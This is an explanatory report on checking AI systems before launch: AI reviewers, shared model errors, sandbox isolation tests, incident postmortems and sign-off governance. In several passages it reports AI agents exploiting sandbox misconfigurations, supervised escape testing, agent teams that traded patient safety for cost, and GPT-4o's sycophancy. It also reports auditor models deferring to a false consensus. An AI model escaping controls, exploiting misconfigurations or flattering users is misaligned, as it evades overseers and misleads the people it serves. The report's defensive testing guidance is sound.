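The table shows what a reviewer could find, but real reviewers miss some of it. In the largest relevant test, which comes from code review, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people confirmed (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*). The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, named the bug in 47.7 percent of cases.

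Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs and missed the rest. Opus 5 caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. The second figure matters more to a project that already has a human check, and it is a good result for a second checker. But the test counted only known bugs, so it doesn't show how much time people would lose on false alarms.

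Joint conditions resemble the bugs that the AI reviewers were worst at finding. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines than if finding it required knowledge of other files or of the running program. In two large company repositories, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent.

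The reviewers also rarely ran the code. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. A comment such as "all doses in milligrams" could hide the hospital's error in the same way, so the integrator should tell the reviewer to work out each unit from the code and the data.

There is less evidence on configuration files. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) reports that a language model found more misconfigurations than rule-based tools in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but gave inconsistent results for files whose effect on security depends on the wider deployment. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty network configurations. The models showed some ability to diagnose the faults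 but struggled to produce correct and safe repairs. An AI reviewer should therefore have read-only access and leave corrections to an engineer.

Missing settings may be especially hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The missing isolation controls in the Irregular tests may have been a similar omission. A coverage table should help, because the reviewer can look for each required control instead of having to notice that one is missing.

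The strongest reason to use AI reviewers is how much they can read. A model can go through every order in a log, whereas a person can check only a sample. For a similar reason, Anthropic used Claude to search its evaluation transcripts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of research papers, and several praised the AI reviewers for examining the raw code. One thought the AI reviewers did better than the human reviewers only in this respect.

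However, a model can open the faulty file and still miss the bug. Yang and colleagues found that the leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of their reviews but correctly identified the bug in 56.2 percent.

### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so adding a second model as a reviewer may not catch the errors the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

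| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the HuggingFace questions and 2.2 points on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway:

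CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that each answer 80 percent of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 64 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 82 percent, CAPA is 0.18/0.36, or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

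Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another test, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. If one model writes a configuration and a similar model reviews it, the reviewer may therefore approve the writer's mistakes.

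Those tests used older models, but newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, a project that measures how often two reviewers miss the same error can't safely use that rate to calculate how much a larger panel will miss.

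Most of this research concerns models that answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, though, at least one model was right. Reviewers of a configuration can pool their reports instead of voting. If only one of three reviewers reports the unit mismatch, an engineer can open both files and confirm the mismatch. Pooling raised the number of planted errors found in Litvak's test from 71 to 93, but Litvak did not measure the false alarms that came with them.

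### Which kinds of variety help

Using a different model usually adds more than running the same model again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on estimation questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. These were small models, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes the same pattern for twelve models that wrote programs.

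Choosing a reviewer model from a different developer does not guarantee that it will make different errors. In the estimation test, pairs of models from the same family did not share detectably more errors than other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that two models from different families, Gemma and Qwen, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how often models fail together, and measuring again whenever one of them changes. At the hospital, the integrator could plant twenty errors in a copy of the files and see which ones each reviewer misses.

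Giving one model several roles, such as "security reviewer" and "clinical reviewer", probably adds little independence. In the programming test, changing the prompting strategy had a negligible effect on whether programs failed together. A prompt can make a single reviewer more thorough, however. Yang and colleagues compared several arrangements built around GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Arrangement | Finds bugs people caught | Finds bugs people missed | Cost per change |
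|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| One run, with a prompt asking for comprehensive findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36–1.81 |
| Three runs of the same model, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14–7.48 |
| One run each of three models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57–6.91 |

Three runs of one model did slightly better here than three different models, which seems to conflict with the research on shared errors. This may be because a single run often stopped early, so repeated runs found more by searching for longer. The better prompt did at least as well for a fraction of the cost, so a project should improve its first AI reviewer's instructions before it pays for two more reviewers.

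**Different information** matters most for joint conditions, because adding more models won't reveal that a file uses micrograms if none of them has that file. Some direct evidence also supports using **a different method**. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested ways to remove false alarms from a list of possible bugs. When a conventional analysis program made the final decision, it kept all 40 confirmed bugs and removed 102 false alarms. When a language model decided from the same results, it discarded four of the confirmed bugs and removed only 98 false alarms. The hospital could use an AI reviewer to find places where units might differ, then have ordinary software compare those units whenever a file changes.

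### When AI agents leave problems to one another

Teams of AI agents can also neglect work that falls between their tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

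With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender. The researchers used another Claude model to label the agents' behaviour.

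Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. This closely resembles having an accountable owner with a coverage table. A project with several AI reviewers should likewise name one of them as responsible for the joint conditions.

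AI reviewers, like human ones, shouldn't see one another's conclusions. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a wrong answer and told them that other AI auditors had agreed on it. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software tasks fell from 100 to 23 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect. The auditors existed only in the prompt, so agents that actually work together may behave differently.

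Reassurance about the quality of the work can have a similar effect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent, the model looked up 7.2 fewer facts per draft. The prompt for a configuration review therefore shouldn't mention that four parties have already approved the files.

### How people check after an AI has approved

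People can be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The final decisions were still less accurate after an AI's first opinion (80.8 percent versus 85.0 percent), because the AI flagged more healthy patients.

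This scepticism may fade with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same repositories. The reviewers may have become careless or may have learned which AI changes were safe. Approval rates don't show which, because they don't measure how many bugs got through.

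Medical studies provide more direct evidence, because the researchers knew the right answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They replaced their first judgment with the AI's in 67 cases, and in 38 of those their first judgment had been right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray images became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. For students, the drop in accuracy was 9.6 points.

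On these figures, an AI that is usually right improves the average decision. But a second checker is there to catch the first checker's mistakes, and those are where the AI's answer does harm. Experience gives some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but not those who were very experienced, although only nine readers took part.

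The way an AI presents its findings may affect how well people review them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test in which people reviewed court cases with an assistant that cited passages in the documents. They were more accurate than people working alone and took 24 to 34 percent less time, with no evidence that they overlooked more. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

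*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The blind procedure for human second checks therefore suits AI reviews too. The pharmacist records her own answers before she opens the AI reviewer's report. That report should cite the conflicting lines and list the files the reviewer read, but give no overall verdict such as "approved".

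## Testing the assembled system before it runs

An AI reviewer reads files, which record only what somebody intended. A joint condition depends on the values in force, which can differ from the files without anyone noticing. For example, GitLab, a software development platform, can run AI agents inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks requests to unapproved addresses. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the software can't create the sandbox, the agent runs without it unless someone has made the sandbox a requirement. The settings would still show the sandbox as switched on.

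An accurate file can also mislead. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* documents Hawk, METR's software for running evaluations. One Hawk setting normally lists the outside addresses a sandbox can reach, but when Hawk's proxy carries the sandbox's traffic, this list is empty and the permitted addresses are somewhere else. An engineer who finds the empty list could easily conclude that the sandbox can't reach anything.

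Sometimes the answer to a question about the configuration isn't in any file. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, ran a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the centre learned of the difference from transcripts other evaluators had posted, not from the benchmark's documentation.

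Automated settings checks have the same weakness. LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems, has a check that reads a Claude agent's network configuration and reports whether it is restricted, but the company notes that this check "does not verify runtime enforcement".

Reading the files first is still worthwhile because it takes little time and shows the testers which values to try. But somebody then has to operate the running system and watch what it does.

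### From a joint condition to a test

The parties can work through the joint conditions in their coverage table as follows:

1. Write each condition as an action and a result that anyone can observe.
2. Carry out the action from the place where the model will act.
3. Add actions that must fail, such as an outside connection from a supposedly closed machine.
4. Repeat the tests on every host and every version that will be in use.
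5. Start with a small share of the traffic, and expand only if the results hold.

A pass criterion should describe something the testers can observe, such as "an order for 250 micrograms of a drug with a limit of 200 micrograms produces a warning", rather than "the units agree", which nobody can observe directly. The testers should write the criterion down before the test, so that nobody decides afterwards that a late or partial warning was good enough.

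The result of a connection test depends on where and when it runs, because access can differ between parts of a system and between stages of a run. In Hawk, the program that calls the model has open internet access, while the sandbox where the agent's commands run starts with none. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run with full internet access, which is off by default once the agent takes over. A connection test inside the setup script would therefore succeed whether or not the agent could reach the internet.

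A test that passes when a request fails needs a control. If an engineer requests a web page from a machine whose network is supposed to be closed and gets nothing, the network may be closed, or the engineer may have mistyped the address. The engineer should first check that the same request succeeds from a machine with an open connection.

Test results from one host don't carry over to another. Hawk usually runs sandboxes on a cluster, where its network rules block certain connections. The same task run on a laptop lacks some of those protections. METR tells users of other sandbox providers to verify isolation before relying on it.

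### The hospital's tests

The table below covers the hospital's three joint conditions and several related safeguards. A doctor enters all the orders for a fictitious patient, so nobody receives the drug.

| What has to be true | Test | Result required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator and the limits use the same unit | Order 250 micrograms of a drug whose handbook limit is 200 | A warning appears |
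| The assistant doesn't warn about everything | Order 150 micrograms of the same drug | No warning appears |
| The threshold fits the score scale | Order 2 milligrams, which the classifier is known to score 0.97 | The host's log shows an alert within one minute |
| Someone on duty reads the alerts | Repeat the 2-milligram order at 02:00, once on a weekday and once at a weekend | The pharmacist named on that night's rota replies with the order number within ten minutes |
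| Only authorised staff can change limits | Try to raise a limit from a ward nurse's account | The system refuses |
| The assistant doesn't carry on silently without its classifier | Stop the classifier and repeat the 2-milligram order | The assistant holds the order or shows that the safety check is down |
| Staff can switch the assistant off | Have the night pharmacist use the off switch | Orders go to manual checking within five minutes |

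The original configuration would fail the tests of the unit, the threshold and the night alert. Because these errors can hide one another, the staff need to rerun the tests after each repair.

A test dose slightly above the limit exposes the error. The faulty assistant compares a number of milligrams with 200, so it gives no warning for any dose from 0.2 to 200 milligrams. It does give a warning for a dose as high as 500 milligrams, so a tester who enters only that dose will pass the faulty system.

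The pharmacist should reply with the order number because an automatic receipt shows only that a message arrived. The hospital shouldn't tell her when the test will happen, because she might then watch the inbox more closely than usual. Her manager should know the time so that somebody can stop her from calling a ward about a patient who doesn't exist.

The emergency shutdown is easy to forget because nobody uses it in normal work. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance for organisations that test AI agents, lists testing the shutdown among its key actions.

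### Testing a closed network

One failed attempt to load a web page is weak evidence of a closed network, so the testers need to try each possible route:

| Route | Attempt from the model's machine | Result required if the network should be closed |
|---|---|---|
| Web, by name and by numeric address | Request a page from a server that the testers own | The server's log shows no request |
| Name lookup (DNS) | Look up a new, random name in a domain that the testers own | The domain's name server receives no query |
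| Other runs | Connect to a machine in another run | No connection |
| The cloud host's metadata service, which can supply credentials | Request its fixed address | No reply |
| Tools that the model's provider runs | Ask the model to fetch a page from the testers' server | The server's log shows no request |
| Credentials left on the machine | Try each one against the service it belongs to | None works outside the simulation |
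| The model's API, if the design permits this one connection | Make an ordinary request | A reply arrives |

Testers should try to connect to a server they control, so that they don't contact strangers and can check the server's log to see whether anything got out. The log is more reliable than the connecting program's report because, in some Hawk sandboxes, a proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination, and a scan then reports every port as open.

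When the provider runs some of a model's tools, network isolation depends on both the sandbox's network rules and the model's tool settings. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that the sandbox's rules don't govern web search or code execution on the provider's servers, and that enabling such a tool amounts to granting network access. An evaluator can therefore block the sandbox's network access correctly, and the model will still have access if a colleague leaves web search on in its settings.

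This kind of testing is still new. METR writes that Hawk does not yet probe a sandbox for escape routes before a cyber evaluation, and tells users to read the final network values instead. These values are better evidence than a draft settings file because Hawk has already combined the settings from different sources. But they only describe the rules, so a user who needs proof that the rules are enforced has to attempt the connections.

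A fixed list of routes also misses any route that nobody thought of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses, first by analysing the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has to stop and report if it succeeds.

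An escape test is risky because the escape may succeed. Anthropic therefore wants people to supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, recommends that both people and AI systems test controls, but that AI systems do so only where actions outside the scope couldn't harm critical systems. It also advises evaluators to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Anthropic has some evidence of this from its own evaluations, where models used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

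A cyber evaluation also needs a test that must succeed. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* recommends running a known solution through the real environment and its scoring, and treating anything below a perfect score as a possible misconfiguration. A change to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, once made many evaluations impossible to solve. Running known solutions automatically would have revealed the problem early. Without that check, developers might have blamed the model for the failures.

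Anthropic warns that solvability affects safety as well as accuracy, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. Irregular's deliberately impossible tasks can't pass a solvability test, so their safety depends even more on the isolation tests.

Some joint conditions can be removed instead of tested. Anthropic asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The statement about access becomes false if somebody opens the network, but the instruction remains valid either way. However, the instruction doesn't block access, and a model may ignore it.

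### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike, a security company, installs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers and sends it new detection rules as configuration files, without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files crashed computers around the world after several checks had passed.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that supported a new type of rule. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value for that input. The sensor tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft put the number of affected devices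 at about 8.5 million. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

| Step | What it tested | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Whether the code compiled | Nothing compared the 21 defined inputs with the 20 supplied |
| Development tests, including 12 fixed automated cases | Whether data flowed correctly and produced the right alerts | Every automated case had a wildcard for the 21st input |
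| Stress test | Use of resources, effect on performance, number of detections | The test rule matched any value |
| Content Validator, a program that checks new rules | Whether the rule fitted the definition | The definition said 21 |
| First live rules | Normal use on customers' computers | These rules also had a wildcard for the 21st input |

No step ran a rule with a specific 21st value on a sensor that received its inputs from the real code. The Content Validator compared two documents that were both written for 21 inputs. But checking documents doesn't fully explain the failure, because the stress test and the first live rules did run on working sensors. They passed because neither used a specific 21st value, so the mismatch had no effect.

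CrowdStrike also relied on thorough testing of the first rule of the new type, without putting every later rule through the same testing. It now tests every rule that way, and tests each input with specific values. In the hospital, passing a test with one drug would similarly be weak evidence about a drug whose limit comes from a different part of the table.

CrowdStrike also added a check that does not require running the system. It compares the number of inputs when engineers build the sensor, and would have caught this error before any testing. When engineers already know which two numbers have to agree, comparing them directly is better than running a test.

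This is CrowdStrike's account of its own mistake, but outsiders can check part of it. The published crash record shows 20 valid inputs followed by an address that points to no usable memory.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own *API* (an interface for other programs), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

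| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Output corruption, August 25 to September 2 | A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally made very unlikely words likely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's API only | Not published |
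| Word-selection error, from late August to September 12 | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; on Anthropic's API only | Not published |

The routing error broke a joint condition, because the router and the servers have to agree on which requests go where. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much worse without changing the model. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

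Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, measures performance, has engineers try the system by hand, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its overall score barely changes. That recovery would be less reassuring at the hospital, because one wrong digit in a patient's weight could go straight to the dose calculator.

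The evaluations were also noisy, and some of the bugs affected few requests. When 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, a test of 100 separate conversations had a 45 percent chance of including no misrouted ones. Testers would have needed about 370 conversations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, or about 1,660 on Bedrock when misrouting there peaked, and the misrouted answers might still have looked normal. Longer conversations would have added little, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

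Testing the condition directly is far more efficient. If the router's log records the length of each request and the server that answered it, an engineer can search the whole log for mismatches between the two without judging any answers.

The word-selection error was harder to test for. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, and it changed depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and then fail. Engineers who test a model on its own, with debugging switched on, may therefore see correct answers that users don't get. Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

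User complaints didn't make the cause clear either, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A hospital that protects patients' records would face a similar obstacle, which is another reason to test with fictitious patients.

### Starting with a small share of traffic

A gradual launch helps more when errors are easy to notice. CrowdStrike's crash was obvious. If the company had first sent the rule to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to accept them. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its bugs were subtle enough to go unnoticed at that stage.

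The hospital's errors are also hard to notice. Suppose it launches the assistant on one ward for a week, and the ward places 700 orders. If one order in 200 exceeds its limit, there is a 97 percent chance that the week includes at least one excessive order. But the staff will learn nothing from that order if they just wait for the assistant to warn them. A pharmacist has to check every order by hand that week and compare her list with the assistant's warnings.

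METR recommends launching one small evaluation run before scaling up. Isolation still has to be tested before that run, because an AI system on an open network can attack a real company in a single run.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test covers only the conditions someone tried. Suppose an evaluator has 200 test machines and two of them have an open connection that should be blocked. Testing one machine chosen at random misses the problem 99 percent of the time, and testing 20 still misses it 81 percent of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by having every machine automatically try the forbidden connections when a run starts, and blocking the run if any attempt succeeds.

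A tester can also share the mistake the test is supposed to find. If the integrator's engineer believes the hospital's limits are in milligrams, he reads the limit of 200 micrograms as 200 milligrams and orders 250 milligrams to exceed it. The assistant compares 250 with 200 and gives a warning, so the test passes. A pharmacist who takes the limit from the drug handbook would order 250 micrograms and find the error. The person who chooses the test values should therefore work from the requirement, not the configuration.

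More testing by the same engineer wouldn't help with this common-cause error, since he would repeat the mistake for every drug.

### Which tests to keep when time is short

A long series of tests before each simulation isn't realistic on a schedule as short as Irregular's, but much of the work can happen earlier. The evaluator can run the solution script and the supervised escape test when it builds an environment, before any customer is waiting. Anthropic suggests doing the escape testing at length before an evaluation begins.

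The automatic connection test is short enough to keep in every run. If it delays each simulation by 30 seconds, it adds about 42 hours of machine time across 5,000 simulations. Without such a test, checking for problems afterwards can mean searching a very large number of runs, as Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 past runs for signs that a model had reached the internet.

The US agencies' advice on restarting agents after an incident is a reasonable minimum for the other tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should first confirm that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted addresses and shutdown mechanisms work. These controls also matter on a first launch because they limit the harm from errors that other tests missed.

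If the hospital has to cut tests, it could start with those for errors that users would quickly notice, such as the 150-microgram order, which only tests for false warnings. It should keep the tests of the excessive order, the night alert and the off switch, because they can catch errors that might otherwise stay hidden until a patient is harmed. The excessive order takes a few minutes to test. The night alert takes little work but has to be tested at night, so the schedule must allow at least one night before launch.

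An evaluator that doesn't have time for even the connection test should postpone the run. A laboratory could instead leave the model's usual safeguards on, but the evaluation would measure less of what the model can do, and the safeguards might not stop every attack on an outside system.

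## Deciding who signs off and who can stop a launch

Somebody must have the authority to postpone an evaluation run if a connection test is missing, or a hospital launch if the night alert fails a week beforehand. The parties therefore need to agree in advance whose approval a launch requires, what that approval means, and who can stop the system once it is running.

### What a signature should mean

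If the cloud host signs a form marked "configuration approved", a reader can't tell whether the host examined the whole configuration or sent one test message. In a useful sign-off, the party states what it checked and how, what it did not check, and what it assumed about the other parties' work. People may be reluctant to list what they did not check because it looks like an admission of poor work, but the other parties need that list most, to see which checks still need to be done.

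Suppose the hospital project had skipped the coverage table and gone straight to signing. For the alert that should reach a pharmacist, the four statements might read:

| Party | Checked | Did not check | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The classifier gives dangerous test orders high scores | Where alerts go | The integrator has set up an alert route |
| Host | A test message reached the alert address on March 3 at 14:10 | Whether anyone reads the messages | The integrator chose an inbox that staff watch |
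| Integrator | The address in the settings is the one the hospital supplied | Whether anyone reads the inbox at night | The hospital has someone on duty at all hours |
| Hospital | The inbox belongs to the pharmacy | Where alerts go after 18:00 | The integrator sends night alerts somewhere else |

The person who decides on the launch then writes underneath:

> The launch is not approved. Nobody has checked that a person reads alerts between 18:00 and 08:00. The integrator and the hospital each assume that the other has arranged this, and it has no owner. The chief pharmacist will name an owner by March 10. The launch cannot go ahead until a test at 02:00 has passed.

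All four parties could truthfully have signed a form that said "alerts: OK", because each had checked something about the alerts and found it in order.

Silence should never count as approval. If a project manager writes "we launch on Monday unless anyone objects", a reviewer who is on holiday and doesn't read the message counts as having approved. If each of four reviewers independently has a 10 percent chance of not reading it, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of them doesn't. Requiring an answer lets one slow party delay everyone else. Each party can name a deputy to limit the delay, but the manager shouldn't answer for a party that hasn't replied.

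"Approved, provided that the alert address is corrected" counts as an approval only after someone has corrected the address and repeated the test. If the hospital wants to launch without the correction, it needs a *waiver*, a written decision to go ahead with a requirement unmet. The waiver should give the reason, its expiry date, and the name of the person who accepts the risk.

### One owner, a committee or a technical authority

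The launch decision can belong to one accountable owner, such as the chief pharmacist. Everyone then knows whom to call and, afterwards, who decided, and she can decide in minutes. But she may not know enough about score scales to question the developer's evidence. If her manager also judges her on meeting the launch date, she has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably.

A committee brings more knowledge to the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisory group therefore can't stop a launch if the leadership disagrees with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before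 it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

If a committee decides by majority, it can outvote the only member who knows about a problem. For example, the pharmacy manager may be the only one who knows that nobody reads the inbox at night, while his four colleagues all have good results from their own checks. Giving every member a veto solves this but stops more safe launches. If each member wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe launches, independently of the others, a committee of five blocks 23 percent of them and a committee of eight blocks 34 percent. A narrower veto would keep much of the benefit. Members could block a launch only over conditions they own or check, and they would have to state what evidence would change their minds. Members may also put less effort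 into a shared decision, as people do with shared checks, and a committee can't easily meet at 02:00.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a third arrangement after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia killed seven astronauts in 2003. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority at NASA, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. A manager could then no longer waive a requirement to meet a deadline. Graham Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board called deadlines an important management tool in its recommendations, as published by Spaceflight Now, but wanted NASA to evaluate them regularly so that it recognised and accepted any risk it was adding to meet them.

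NASA put the new authority in its Chief Engineer's office. According to its report on SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed the changes thought this met the intent of the board's recommendations because the programme's budget and schedule pressures did not bind the authority. According to a more critical set of observations from the review, also on SpaceRef, NASA's leaders concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before the next flight and missed opportunities to address long-standing dysfunctional behaviour. An organisation can therefore create an independent office without changing how people treat bad news. An authority that never has to answer for a late launch may also refuse too often, and one that only enforces written requirements won't notice a missing requirement.

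The hospital can combine the three arrangements. All four parties present their statements at a meeting, and the chief pharmacist makes the launch decision. The hospital's clinical safety officer, who reports to the medical director and has no part in the project, decides on every waiver. A small organisation without such an officer can let somebody else outside the project decide on waivers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

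Sometimes the numbers favour a launch and the experts have doubts. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launch:

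| Source | What it showed | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (fixed sets of questions) | Generally good results, including for behaviour | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Some worried more about tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

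OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of the results from the automated tests and the user trial.

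The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. In its user trials, the company looks at the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences and how much they use the model. A model that has learned to give agreeable answers would do well in such a trial, so the trial could miss a fault that the training introduced. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

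In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as its deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

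The testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update look justified in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such doubts are. Blocking every launch that feels slightly off could stop many good ones. A better response is to test the doubt by having the owner ask the tester for examples of replies that felt wrong, and having an engineer measure how often the old and new versions produce them. This might have delayed the GPT-4o update by a few days. A sign-off form should list each unresolved doubt on its own line, with the name of the person who has to resolve it.

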